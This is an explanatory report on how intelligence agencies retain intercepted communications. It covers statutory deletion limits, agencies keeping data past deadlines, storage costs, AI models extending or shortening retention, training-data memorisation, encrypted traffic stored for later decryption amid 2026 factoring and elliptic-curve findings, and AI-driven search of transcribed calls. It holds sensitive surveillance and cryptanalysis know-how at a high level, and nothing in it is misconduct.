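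These procedures apply to Section 702 collection, and a court reviews them. Section 309 of the intelligence authorisation act for 2015 sets the limit for collection without a court order, mostly under Executive Order 12333. Section 309 now appears in the U.S. Code as *Procedures for the retention of incidentally acquired communications*. Agencies may not keep a private call or message for more than five years unless one of seven exceptions applies. The exceptions for intelligence value, evidence of crime and encryption resemble the Section 702 rules. Agencies can also keep communications if everyone involved seems to be foreign, if an imminent threat to life requires it, or if they need the data for technical or compliance purposes, which include court orders.

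The seventh exception lets the head of an agency approve longer storage, without a judge's involvement, to protect national security. The agency head must give the congressional intelligence committees a written certification that states why the information will be kept longer, for how long, which information is covered and the steps taken to protect Americans' privacy.

Representative Justin Amash urged the House to reject the bill in December 2014, arguing that Section 309 would for the first time give a statutory basis for keeping Americans' communications gathered without a court order. The House passed it by 325 votes to 100. Section 309 sets a retention limit that Congress had not previously put into law, but it also requires agencies' procedures to "permit the acquisition, retention, and dissemination" of communications within that limit.

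Section 309 protects the supplier in Istanbul less, because it lets an agency keep a message between two foreigners indefinitely. Executive Order 14086 partly fills this gap by requiring agencies to apply the same retention periods to foreigners' personal information as to comparable information about Americans. A president can revoke the order at any time, while changing Section 309 would take an act of Congress.

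The U.S. Congress could also tighten the Section 702 limits. A pending reform bill, H.R. 7901, has a section on how long agencies may keep the data. But the main effort this autumn has been to renew the law quickly. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes a push by Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner to renew it before newly elected members arrive.

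### Records that outlived their limit

Agencies have sometimes kept data longer than their own rules allowed. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported on the NSA inspector general's review of two data stores in the agency's main content repository. The reviewers found that the NSA had kept "a small percentage" of a large number of items past their legal and policy limits. The software that calculated when to delete an item did not always use the most specific rule attached to it, and the NSA was late in updating its retention policy. The summary does not include a count, but a small percentage of a very large store could be millions of messages.

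In a November 2015 opinion, later declassified, Judge Thomas Hogan of the FISC criticised the NSA for failing to purge improperly collected data for more than four years. He was more disappointed that the government had not plainly told the court during that time. In Britain, a tribunal ruled in January 2023 that MI5, the domestic security service, had unlawfully held large amounts of people's data because it had not followed the rules on reviewing and deleting it. The failings went back to late 2014, and managers had known of serious problems for years before they told the oversight body.

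These three cases show that agencies can keep records several years past the official deletion date without any outsider noticing. The cases involved neglect, and none shows an agency secretly building a permanent archive. Official oversight eventually exposed the problem in all three.

Courts can also stop deletion, sometimes at the request of people who object to the surveillance. In early 2014 the NSA was about to delete phone records that had reached the five-year limit, but the records were evidence in lawsuits that privacy groups had brought over the programme. The Justice Department asked the FISC for permission to keep them. Judge Reggie Walton refused on 7 March, citing the privacy of the people in the records. Three days later a federal judge in San Francisco hearing one of the lawsuits ordered the government to preserve them, and Walton then allowed the government to keep them.

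A similar case involving OpenAI in 2025 drew far more attention. The company normally erased a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. In the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others, the publishers argued that deleted chats might contain evidence of users bypassing their paywalls. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered the free and paid consumer versions of ChatGPT and many business customers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It did not cover large corporate accounts or customers with a contract under which OpenAI stored nothing.

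OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users who had nothing to do with the case, but the district judge upheld the order. The obligation to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, though the company had to keep what it had already saved. For more than four months, OpenAI kept chats that users had tried to delete, and most users had no chance to object. It put the saved logs in a separate system with restricted access, and no government agency received them. Investigators could still have sought a warrant for chats that would normally have been deleted.

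### What it costs to keep every call

Cost used to be a reason to delete records. An old NSA retention schedule in the National Archives required staff to wipe tapes of intercepted radiotelephone calls once they had finished their analysis and reports. It also set fixed periods after which tapes from special projects were reused, and required a yearly review of anything with a retention period of more than eight years.

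That reason largely no longer applies to speech. A common phone codec compresses a voice to 8 kilobits a second, or 60 kilobytes a minute, so one trillion minutes of calls would take up 60 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). Transcripts are much smaller. At 150 words a minute and about six characters a word, a minute of speech takes up 900 bytes, and a trillion minutes take up 0.9 petabytes. For scale, Americans use more than two trillion mobile voice minutes a year, according to the wireless trade group CTIA.

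The table prices both versions, using round figures close to retail prices for drives and list prices for cloud storage.

| | Audio (60 petabytes) | Transcripts (0.9 petabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard drives, one copy, at $30 a terabyte | $1.8 million | $27,000 |
| Ordinary cloud storage, at $21 a terabyte a month | $15 million a year | $230,000 a year |
| Slow archive storage, at $1 a terabyte a month | $720,000 a year | $11,000 a year |

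The drive prices are a minimum, because a real system would also need spare copies, servers, buildings and staff. A large intelligence agency could afford even ten times as much. Transcribing and reading the calls would cost extra.

In June 2013, soon after Tim Clemente's remarks on CNN, Internet Archive founder Brewster Kahle similarly estimated that all the phone calls made in the United States in a year would fill 272 petabytes. He put the cost of a system to store and process them at about $27 million to buy and $2 million a year in electricity. The purchase price, including servers, works out to about $100,000 a petabyte. The total was about a quarter of one percent of the NSA's budget that year, which was $10.8 billion according to leaked documents. Kahle showed that recording every call was affordable, but not that anyone was doing it.

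Estimates for the NSA's data centre in Bluffdale, Utah, which cost about $1.5 billion to build, are much further apart. William Binney put its capacity at five zettabytes, or five million petabytes. Kahle, working from blueprints that *Forbes* obtained in 2013, estimated that the floor could hold 10,000 racks of 1.2 petabytes each, or 12,000 petabytes in total. The internet engineer Paul Vixie assumed bigger racks with less storage in each and estimated less than 3,000 petabytes.

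Binney's figure of five zettabytes looks far too high, because that much storage would have cost $500 billion at Kahle's price. Vixie's and Kahle's lower estimates are guesses based on floor space, and the government has never published the real capacity. Either estimate is big enough for the trillion-minute example. Vixie's upper limit would hold 50 years of calls at that rate, and Kahle's would hold 200.

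Neither version of the Utah centre would hold all internet traffic. Cisco, which makes network equipment, estimated that world internet traffic in 2013 came to about 51,000 petabytes a month, which would have filled Kahle's version in a week. Most of that traffic was video, which an agency could discard. Keeping all of a country's calls, texts and emails is cheap, but keeping all of its traffic is expensive, so an agency that says it stores everything must be leaving out the bulky parts. Law and access now do more than price to limit how many conversations a government keeps.

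### How language models could weaken the five-year limit

The five-year limit has always depended on a shortage of analysts. An agency collects far more than they can read, so most messages reach their deletion date without anyone having judged them useful. *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, an essay on the national security law site Just Security, describes how a language model could change this by going through the whole store and writing a reason for keeping each message, faster than any human staff could. An official would still have to approve the requests, but approval becomes a weaker check as their number grows. Analysts might also mark more material as useful because a model could later find connections in it that they had missed. The five-year clock "would still run", but much less data would be deleted when it ran out.

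The time needed to check justifications is a reason to worry about approval. If a model drafted 10,000 justifications a day and an analyst spent one minute on each, checking one day's output would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. In practice the analyst would check only a sample or stop checking.

The essay focuses mainly on the senior official who signs extensions, but that may be the stronger part of the system. Under the NSA's procedures, one signature already covers a whole category of communications, so an AI model would save little work, and the court learns of each decision. The ordinary finding that a specific item has intelligence value is the weaker part. It lasts indefinitely and is not reported to the court, and until now the main check on it has been the time it takes a person to read the item.

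The FBI's rules have a similar weakness. The FBI can keep a reviewed message for 15 years but an unreviewed one for only five. If a model's reading counted as review, the FBI could keep its whole store for 15 years by running a model over it, even if the model found nothing useful. One provision suggests that the drafters had human readers in mind, but it applies only to spam. When a search brings up messages marked as spam, the FBI must treat them as unreviewed unless there has also been a manual review or a proper query.

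A model could also speed up deletion. The NSA must destroy information about Americans "at the earliest practicable point" at which staff can see that it is clearly irrelevant. Human readers often never make that judgment, so irrelevant messages stay until they expire. A model that could identify them on arrival would allow much earlier deletion. Whether AI lengthens or shortens retention therefore depends on how the agency uses it, and the incentives favour keeping records. An analyst who deletes something important may be held responsible after an attack, but analysts rarely face consequences for keeping too much. No public evidence shows that any agency uses models to extend retention or to speed up deletion.

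### Whether deletion works once a model has learned from the data

The rules on how long agencies can keep intercepted emails were written for databases. If an agency trains a language model on the emails, the training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Some trace of the emails remains in the weights even if the agency deletes the emails from its database five years later.

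ODNI's interim guidance of November 2024 on foundation models (large general-purpose AI systems) dealt with part of this problem. It treats buying a model differently from changing one. An agency that buys a commercial model has not normally "collected" the data the company trained it on. Whether it has depends on whether the agency can access that data in its original form, including by reverse engineering, and has "the authorization and intent to do so". This intent test resembles the old Defense Intelligence Agency idea of collection as "gathering, plus".

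The rules are stricter if an agency trains the model further on its own intelligence data, because it must then follow its existing rules on using, searching, keeping and sharing that data. If the training data came from Executive Order 12333 collection, the search rules also apply to users' prompts. Before using data from FISA surveillance, the agency must consult the Justice Department and ODNI. ODNI promised to revisit the guidance every six months.

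Tal Feldman, a law student at Yale, argues in *The Collection Fallacy*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of National Security Law & Policy*, that the Pentagon's rules for keeping, sharing and searching records cannot work once the records are used to train an AI model. He claims that a model stores no copies of its training documents, only weights that the documents have influenced. By his account, if one training document reaches its deletion date, nobody can find and remove its influence, so the agency might have to discard the whole model. Sharing a model might require every user to have clearance for every document it was trained on. The search rules are written for retrieving stored records, but a prompt makes the model generate new text.

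Feldman expects cautious agency lawyers to respond by forbidding in-house model training. Agencies would then buy commercial models whose workings they cannot inspect. He thinks this security risk would be worse than the privacy risk they avoided. He wants an exemption for models that pass tests for leaking personal information, and later wants the rules rewritten to distinguish storing a document from training a model on it. ODNI had not published a revision when he wrote.

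The main evidence against him is that models do sometimes store their training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and checked 1,800 of its outputs against the training set. They found 604 that it had memorised, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of these came from only one document. In 2023 a team that included Carlini asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually stopped and began to print passages from its training data, and the researchers extracted more than 10,000 of them for about $200. Another study from Carlini's group found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to reproduce text word for word if it appears many times in the data.

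Feldman cites some of this research and concedes the risk, but he thinks engineers can manage it. Agencies can filter a model's output for personal details, test the model for leaks before use and log what it produces. These measures reduce leaks to users but leave the data in the model, so someone with access to the weights could switch the filter off. The agency has that access, and a retention limit exists to protect people from the agency as much as from outsiders.

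Differential privacy, another of his safeguards, gets closer to real deletion. It adds random noise during training so that no single record changes the result by much. Formally, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models, the training method M must satisfy

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a very small number and ε measures how much one record can matter. With ε at 0.1, including the Ohio woman's email could make any outcome at most about 11% more likely, apart from δ. The finished model would be nearly the same model it would have been without her email, so there would be little left to delete. With ε at 8, a value that researchers have often used for language models, the factor is nearly 3,000 and the formal promise is weak. The promise also covers one record at a time. A person with 2,000 emails in the data, or a fact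 that appears in many people's messages, gets much less protection.

Feldman is right that an agency can't reliably remove one document from a trained model. The standard way to remove it exactly is to retrain the model without it. He takes this as a reason to relax the retention rule for models, but a defender of the rule could take it as a reason not to train models on data that has a deletion date.

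The practical burden may also be smaller than he suggests. Agencies know the five-year deadlines in advance and will probably replace most models long before the deadlines arrive, so they could leave expiring data out of the next model. Engineers can also split the training data into parts and train a separate model on each, so that deleting a record requires retraining only one model. Unscheduled deletions are harder. The NSA must destroy some communications as soon as staff recognise what they are. When the government decides that it should never have targeted an account, the NSA has 30 days to finish destroying what it collected from that account. A model trained on the account's messages would need retraining within those 30 days.

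Agencies can avoid the problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged and having it look up records in a separate database when someone asks a question. Once the agency deletes a record, the model can no longer find it, although a summary it wrote earlier may survive. Feldman accepts that this design fits existing law more easily, but objects that it is slower, depends on a well-kept database and may perform worse than a model trained for the job.

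## Encrypted messages kept for later decryption

The NSA's five-year limit on keeping Section 702 data starts for an encrypted message only on the day the agency decrypts it. Under its 2024 minimisation procedures, the NSA may keep anything that "reasonably appears to be encrypted or to contain secret meaning" for as long as the material is "subject to, or of use in, cryptanalysis" (codebreaking). If the NSA captured an encrypted message from the Ohio woman to her supplier this year and decrypted it in 2046, it could keep the text until 2051. The agency may also keep keys and login credentials from messages for as long as they help its codebreakers.

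The government publishes no count of the encrypted messages that agencies keep under this rule or the similar exception in Section 309.

Engineers call this practice "store now, decrypt later". On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned in a press release that "Adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available" (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The agency gave no evidence, and its own rules allow it to collect encrypted information for later decryption too. Security engineers plan for the threat without waiting for proof, because copying traffic from a cable leaves no trace the sender could find.

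### What encryption hides

Transport encryption, indicated by the padlock in a web browser, protects data traveling between a user's device and a company's server. The company decrypts the data on arrival, so it can read the user's email and hand over a readable copy. Transport encryption therefore does not stop the government from collecting data from providers under Section 702, and the ordinary five-year retention limit applies to what they supply.

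End-to-end encryption, which Signal and WhatsApp use, keeps the keys on the users' own devices. The company passes on messages that it cannot read.

| | What a cable tap reveals | What the company can hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Transport encryption | Internet addresses, times, amounts of data and usually the name of the site | The content and the metadata |
| End-to-end encryption | The same | Account details and, for many services, who messaged whom and when |
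| End-to-end encryption with an ordinary cloud backup | The same | The messages too, if the backup company holds the key |

Backups are the largest gap for most users. WhatsApp has offered end-to-end encrypted backups since 2021, but users have to switch them on. Under Apple's standard settings, Apple can open a user's iCloud backup, which includes the key to their synced messages. Apple offers a stronger setting, but stopped offering it to new users in Britain in February 2025 after a government demand for access. Either person's backup can expose a conversation, so the supplier's could expose everything the Ohio woman wrote to him.

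The metadata can be detailed. According to an internal FBI guide from January 2021 that the transparency group Property of the People obtained, WhatsApp could report the source and destination of a target's messages every 15 minutes. Neither kind of encryption helps if an agency seizes or hacks the phone.

### Forward secrecy

The two ends of a secure connection use a public-key method to agree on a secret key, then a faster cipher to encrypt the data with that key. Plans to decrypt old traffic almost always target the public-key method.

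In the older method of setting up an encrypted connection, the browser chose a secret, encrypted it with the website's public RSA key and sent it to the site. The website used the same key for months or years. Anyone who had recorded the traffic and later obtained the matching private key, by theft, court order or calculation, could decrypt all of it. In 2013 the FBI obtained an order for the private keys of Lavabit, the email service Snowden used. The owner handed them over and closed the service.

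Forward secrecy removes this weakness by using a fresh key for each session. The browser picks a random number a and sends g^a, and the server picks b and sends g^b, where g is a public value and the arithmetic takes place in a system where powers are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Both sides then calculate g^(ab), derive the session key from it, and erase a and b. The website's long-term key only signs the exchange to prove who the server is, so someone who steals it later can't use it to decrypt recorded sessions. TLS 1.3, the current standard for secure web connections, dropped the older RSA key exchange in 2018.

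Forward secrecy does not protect a recorded session from an attacker who can compute a from g^a, because the recording contains g^a and g^b, which together with a are enough to recover the session key. Fresh keys still add work, because the attacker has to repeat the computation for every session.

### The 2026 factoring records

An attacker can calculate an RSA private key by factoring the public one, a large number made by multiplying two primes. The public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026 Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one. Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors (GPUs). The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026)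 reports Weis's warning that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large GPU fleets.

The work that the best general factoring method needs for a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number, or around 900 GPU-years. That is a month on 10,000 GPUs, although one stage is hard to spread across many machines. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents also found a cheaper way to factor keys of this size (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). The tracking website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that the 2048-bit keys now in general use are about 35 billion times harder to factor than the September record. At Weis's speed, one key would take about a trillion GPU-years.

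Websites moved off 1024-bit keys more than a decade ago, so the danger is mainly to old recordings.

| Old captured traffic | Would factoring a 1024-bit RSA key open it? |
|---|---|
| Web sessions, mostly from before about 2014, that used the key to send the session secret | Yes, every recorded session under that key |
| Emails encrypted with PGP, an early email encryption program, to a 1024-bit RSA key | Yes, every recorded email to that key |
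| Web sessions with forward secrecy, where the RSA key only signed the exchange | No |
| Web sessions under 2048-bit RSA keys | No |
| Signal and WhatsApp messages | No, because they use a different system, elliptic curves |

Some even older traffic was never secure. *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) describes using an ordinary desktop computer to factor a 512-bit key that Netscape's browser trusted in 1999. A different result from September let researchers forge 1024-bit RSA signatures, but it would not help an agency decrypt messages because it does not recover the private key (Schneier, 2026).

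Some old sessions were vulnerable despite forward secrecy because many servers ran the g^a exchange with the same few 1024-bit primes. After one huge calculation for a prime, an attacker could decrypt individual sessions that used it with little further computation. David Adrian and colleagues estimated in 2015 that breaking one such prime would allow eavesdropping on two-thirds of the servers for virtual private networks (VPNs), which companies use to connect remote staff. They thought leaked NSA documents about decrypting VPN traffic were consistent with such an attack, but the documents do not describe the agency's method.

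### The December 2026 warning about elliptic curves

Most recent traffic depends on elliptic curves, which give the same security as RSA with much shorter keys. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the systems, are withholding the methods, and see no immediate threat to the public. US agencies had said on 2 December that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", though the NSA called for a faster move to new encryption.

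Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concluded from the wording of the NSA advisory that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thought 2048-bit RSA and the larger curve P-384 might do as a stopgap (Valsorda, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. No public paper shows how much any curve has weakened, according to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026).

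If Valsorda is right, the consequences for stored traffic are serious. Wang (2026) notes in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that 256-bit curves were the default in Chrome, Firefox, Signal and WhatsApp until recently. A practical attack would make it possible to decrypt recorded sessions that used these curves, and software updates cannot protect recordings already made.

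Wang also speculates that the NSA has known of a weakness since 2015, when it dropped the 256-bit curve P-256 from its recommended list and kept P-384. But the larger curve offers a wider margin against any attack, known or unknown, and Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm in each family, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure.

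### Mosca's inequality and quantum computers

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, gave a simple test for when stored traffic is a problem. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until someone can break it. The data is at risk if

x + y > z

Suppose the last message under the old encryption is sent y years from now and must stay secret for x years after that. If the encryption is broken less than x + y years from now, anyone who stored the message can read it while it still needs to be secret.

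Before this month, most discussion of z was about quantum computers. A large enough one could run Shor's algorithm, which solves both the factoring problem and the elliptic-curve problem quickly. A quantum computer's size is usually given in physical qubits, the basic hardware units. Many physical qubits are needed to make one reliable "logical" qubit.

| Hardware in the 2026 estimate | To break a 256-bit curve | To break 2048-bit RSA |
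|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | Under 500,000 qubits, in minutes | No estimate in the same paper's headline result |
| Neutral atoms | 19,000 to 26,000 qubits | 67,000 to 102,000 qubits |
| Cat qubits, a design that suppresses one kind of error | 29,588 qubits, in 62 minutes | 22,593 qubits, in 3.14 days |

The estimates come, in order, from *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026). The smaller figures depend on hardware that engineers have tested less. Most of the fall in these numbers comes from better methods. The estimated number of qubits needed to break 2048-bit RSA was 20 million in 2021 and had dropped 20-fold by 2025, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for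 TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026).

No existing quantum computer comes close to breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) reports that the largest machines have about 1,200 physical qubits and that experiments have reached at most about 100 logical qubits. The superconducting design needs at least 1,200 logical qubits. If, purely for illustration, the number of physical qubits doubled every year and their quality kept up, machines would have enough for the cat-qubit design in 4.6 years and for the superconducting design in 8.7 years.

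Suppose the Ohio woman's firm sends designs to its supplier that must stay secret for ten years, over a system it will take four years to replace. Then x + y is 14, which exceeds both values of z, so the designs are at risk. They would be safe only if nobody could break the encryption before the end of 2040. For a price list that matters for one year, x + y is 5, so it is at risk if z is 4.6 and safe if z is 8.7.

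Replacing the encryption system can't protect a message that someone has already stored. Its secrecy depends only on whether x, the time it must stay secret, is greater than z, the time until the encryption can be broken. If the December weaknesses lead to an attack on 256-bit curves that needs little computation, z could be close to zero for anyone who has the method.

The time per key also limits how much an agency could read. At 62 minutes each, one cat-qubit machine could open about 23 forward-secret sessions a day, or 8,500 a year. The agency would have to choose them carefully, probably using the metadata, and most of a large store would stay unread for years. Spending three days breaking an old RSA key that protected a whole website's traffic would be far more useful. Nobody outside the companies and the governments they briefed knows whether the new attack takes about as long per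 session.

### The move to post-quantum encryption

Post-quantum encryption relies on mathematical problems that Shor's algorithm does not solve. The main standard for agreeing on keys is ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2024. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the December weaknesses do not affect ML-KEM.

In late October 2025, Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human web traffic reaching its network used post-quantum key agreement. The share has probably risen since, but it covers only the connection between the browser and Cloudflare, and the data may travel further. Among messaging apps, Signal added post-quantum protection to the start of conversations in 2023 and to the keys used later in a conversation in 2025. Apple added it to iMessage in 2024. Messages recorded before these changes have only the older protection.

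Official deadlines have moved closer. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, gives most of the dates below.

| Who must or plans to switch | By when |
|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google's own systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | 2030, moved forward from 2035 |

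In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, against the current standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that were already impractical. The group expects improvements to the attack, however, and still recommends switching, preferably to hybrids that combine methods based on different mathematics.

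Browsers already mostly use a hybrid key exchange that pairs ML-KEM with a 256-bit elliptic curve, and an eavesdropper has to break both to read the session. If the curve turns out to be weak, the secrecy of traffic recorded today will depend almost entirely on ML-KEM.

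## How AI searches a store of messages and calls

For decades, agencies found stored messages by matching words. Search software builds an index, like the one at the back of a book, that lists every term and the records in which it appears. When someone types "detonator", the software retrieves the records on that term's list without scanning the whole store. The government redacts most descriptions of its own search tools, so *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, uses commercial search engines as the nearest public comparison.

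According to *Hierarchical BM25* (2026), a keyword index of a billion documents takes up about 400 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a laptop's drive. BM25, the standard formula for ranking search results, dates from the 1990s. It gives a record a higher score the more often the search words appear in it, the fewer other records contain those words, and the shorter the record is.

This works very well for selectors, because an email address has only one correct spelling. Ordinary language is harder to search. A search for "cocaine" misses messages that call it snow, a search for "Gaddafi" misses "Qadhafi", and a search for an English word misses the same idea in Turkish. A recorded call has no text to index until a person or a machine transcribes it.

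### Searching speech and foreign languages before chatbots

The Intercept's *The Computers Are Listening*, published in May 2015, used Snowden's documents to trace three generations of NSA tools for searching speech. In 2004 the agency introduced RHINEHART, which let analysts search for particular words in incoming calls and in months of past traffic. VoiceRT followed in Baghdad in 2006 and was designed to handle one million recordings a day. By 2013 the NSA was replacing it with a system apparently called SPIRITFIRE, which could also transcribe both sides of a conversation.

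Thomas Drake, a former NSA linguist who became a whistleblower, said the agency wanted such tools after the attacks of September 2001 because "there weren't enough ears." He said the transcripts were imperfect but still useful because he could search them. A 2006 memo described how Persian-speaking analysts searched for "negotiations" and "America" and found a call about the formation of a new Iraqi government. Such memos come from staff who were promoting the tools to colleagues, so they leave out searches that failed.

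It is still not publicly known whether the NSA transcribed Americans' calls. A follow-up article by The Intercept (2015) ruled it out only for the phone-records programme, which collected no audio. All the specific examples in the documents involved interception abroad. Robert Litt, then the top lawyer at ODNI, would neither confirm nor deny that the agency had any particular capability. In Stanford CIS's *How the NSA Converts Spoken Words Into Searchable Text*, Jennifer Granick, a lawyer then at Stanford, asked whether the government could temporarily store every American call, transcribe it and search the text. She thought it could, though it might not be doing so yet.

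These tools still matched words, and the analyst had to know the language. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, tried to remove the need to know the language. Its MATERIAL programme began in October 2017 and ran for 47 months. An analyst would type a query such as "air attack" in English, and the system would search speech and text in another language and return short English summaries. IARPA's *MATERIAL* (2022) lists nine languages, including Pashto, Somali, Swahili and Kazakh, for which engineers had little training data.

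The programme's manager, Carl Rubino, called the result "a game-changer" in HSToday's *Foreign Language Translation for the IC Gets a Machine Learning Boost*. He was praising his own programme, and IARPA's summary gives no accuracy scores. The summary does show that US intelligence was paying for search across languages five years before ChatGPT appeared.

### One call, step by step

Suppose the NSA has listed the Istanbul supplier's phone number as a selector and recorded him talking to a freight agent. He says in Turkish, "Put the small boxes in among the tiles, and have the paper say only tiles. Cem will know." The call is invented, but current search systems usually follow the steps below.

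1. Speech recognition software turns the recording into Turkish text and marks the time of each word.
2. A translation model writes an English version. The system keeps the Turkish too, since a translation can lose a shade of meaning.
3. Software cuts longer transcripts into passages. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, used passages of 1,200 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word, and overlapped them by 100 tokens so that fewer ideas would be cut in half.
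4. A model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together.
5. The system stores the embeddings in an index, next to the keyword index and the metadata.
6. An analyst types a question in plain English. The system turns the question into an embedding too and retrieves the passages closest to it. Most systems also run a keyword search and merge the two lists.
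7. A slower model compares the question with each of the leading passages and puts them in a better order. Engineers call this re-ranking.
8. A language model reads the top few passages and writes an answer, with a link to the moment in the recording that supports each point.

Search that matches on meaning in this way is semantic search. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, a and b:

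cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

A value near 1 means that the passages have nearly the same meaning, and a value near 0 means that they have little in common. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number has an obvious meaning. In a simplified example, an embedding has only three numbers, standing for shipping, concealment and home repair. The analyst asks, "Who has talked about getting goods past customs without declaring them?" Suppose the embedding of that question is (0.8, 0.6, 0).

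| Record | Words shared with the question | Embedding | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's call, in translation | None | (0.7, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.95 |
| A tourist's text: "We got through customs quickly and declared the wine." | "customs", "declared" | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.86 |
| A text to a builder: "The bathroom tiles arrive on Monday." | None | (0.3, 0, 0.9) | 0.25 |

For the call, the top line of the formula is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.92. Dividing by the lengths of the two lists, 1 and 0.97, gives 0.95. A keyword search would return the tourist's record and miss the supplier's. Semantic search ranks the supplier's record first, but the tourist's also scores well because it mentions customs. The re-ranking model sorts out such near misses.

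The supplier may be smuggling, or the small boxes may hold spare tiles that need no separate line on the invoice. The search has only found a call worth checking. Deciding what the call means is inference, which goes wrong in different ways than search does.

The *Texas Law Review* note argues that this kind of search engine probably resembles the automated tools that the FISC recently approved for the CIA and the NSA. Most of the computing happens before anyone runs a search. *As We May Search* (2026) indexed up to a million documents on one Apple M1 computer, and creating the embeddings took over 99% of the set-up time. Searches then ran fast enough for interactive use.

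### Errors in the transcript

Everything later in the process depends on the transcript. The usual measure of its quality is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken

In 2005 the best speech recognition systems had word error rates of around 20–30%. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems. By March 2026 the lowest error rate was 5.4% on English clips from sources such as audiobooks, meetings and talks, and 7.3% on longer recordings.

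Phone calls are harder to transcribe because the audio is poor and people talk over each other and trail off. A director at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA told The Intercept in 2015 that the government was "not very good" at transcribing them. With funding from IARPA, Chattopadhyay, Erdmann and Ostendorf (2026) tested two systems on the standard collections of American phone conversations in *Beyond Fresh Starts*. Their systems had to transcribe as people spoke, so software that processes stored recordings without that constraint could do better. Godambe, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible ASR*, used real customer-service calls in Indian-accented English and in Hindi. For Bambara, a language of Mali, the best system in *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) got nearly half the words wrong.

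| Test | Recordings | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastav and colleagues | English clips, best system | 5.4% |
| Srivastav and colleagues | Longer English recordings, best system | 7.3% |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | American phone conversations | 10–15% |
| Godambe and colleagues | Indian English calls, general-purpose systems | 27–30% |
| Godambe and colleagues | The same calls, after training on similar ones | 12% |
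| Godambe and colleagues | Hindi calls, general-purpose systems | 37–49% |
| Godambe and colleagues | The same Hindi calls, after training on similar ones | 17% |
| *Where Are We At* | Bambara, best system | 47.5% |

The large improvement in the Indian results came from data that a company already had. Godambe and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 hours of customer-service recordings without transcripts, then on 50 hours transcribed by people and several hundred more transcribed by software. An intelligence agency with its own recordings could do the same. The NSA had invested heavily in transcribed intercepts in a growing range of languages, according to a 2009 GCHQ memo published by The Intercept.

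A low overall error rate can hide the errors that matter most in a search, because speech recognition systems get names and technical terms wrong more often than common words. *KeyASRBench* (Wei and Zhao, 2026) tested seven systems on ten hours of Chinese and English podcasts and discussions. The systems' overall error rates were between 5% and 13%, but they got 14–34% of the key names and terms wrong. Wei and Zhao deliberately picked difficult clips, but the systems still got 11–27% wrong on a separate half-hour chosen without regard to difficulty. In one sentence with an overall error rate under 2%, a system transcribed "Claude Code" as "Cloud Code".

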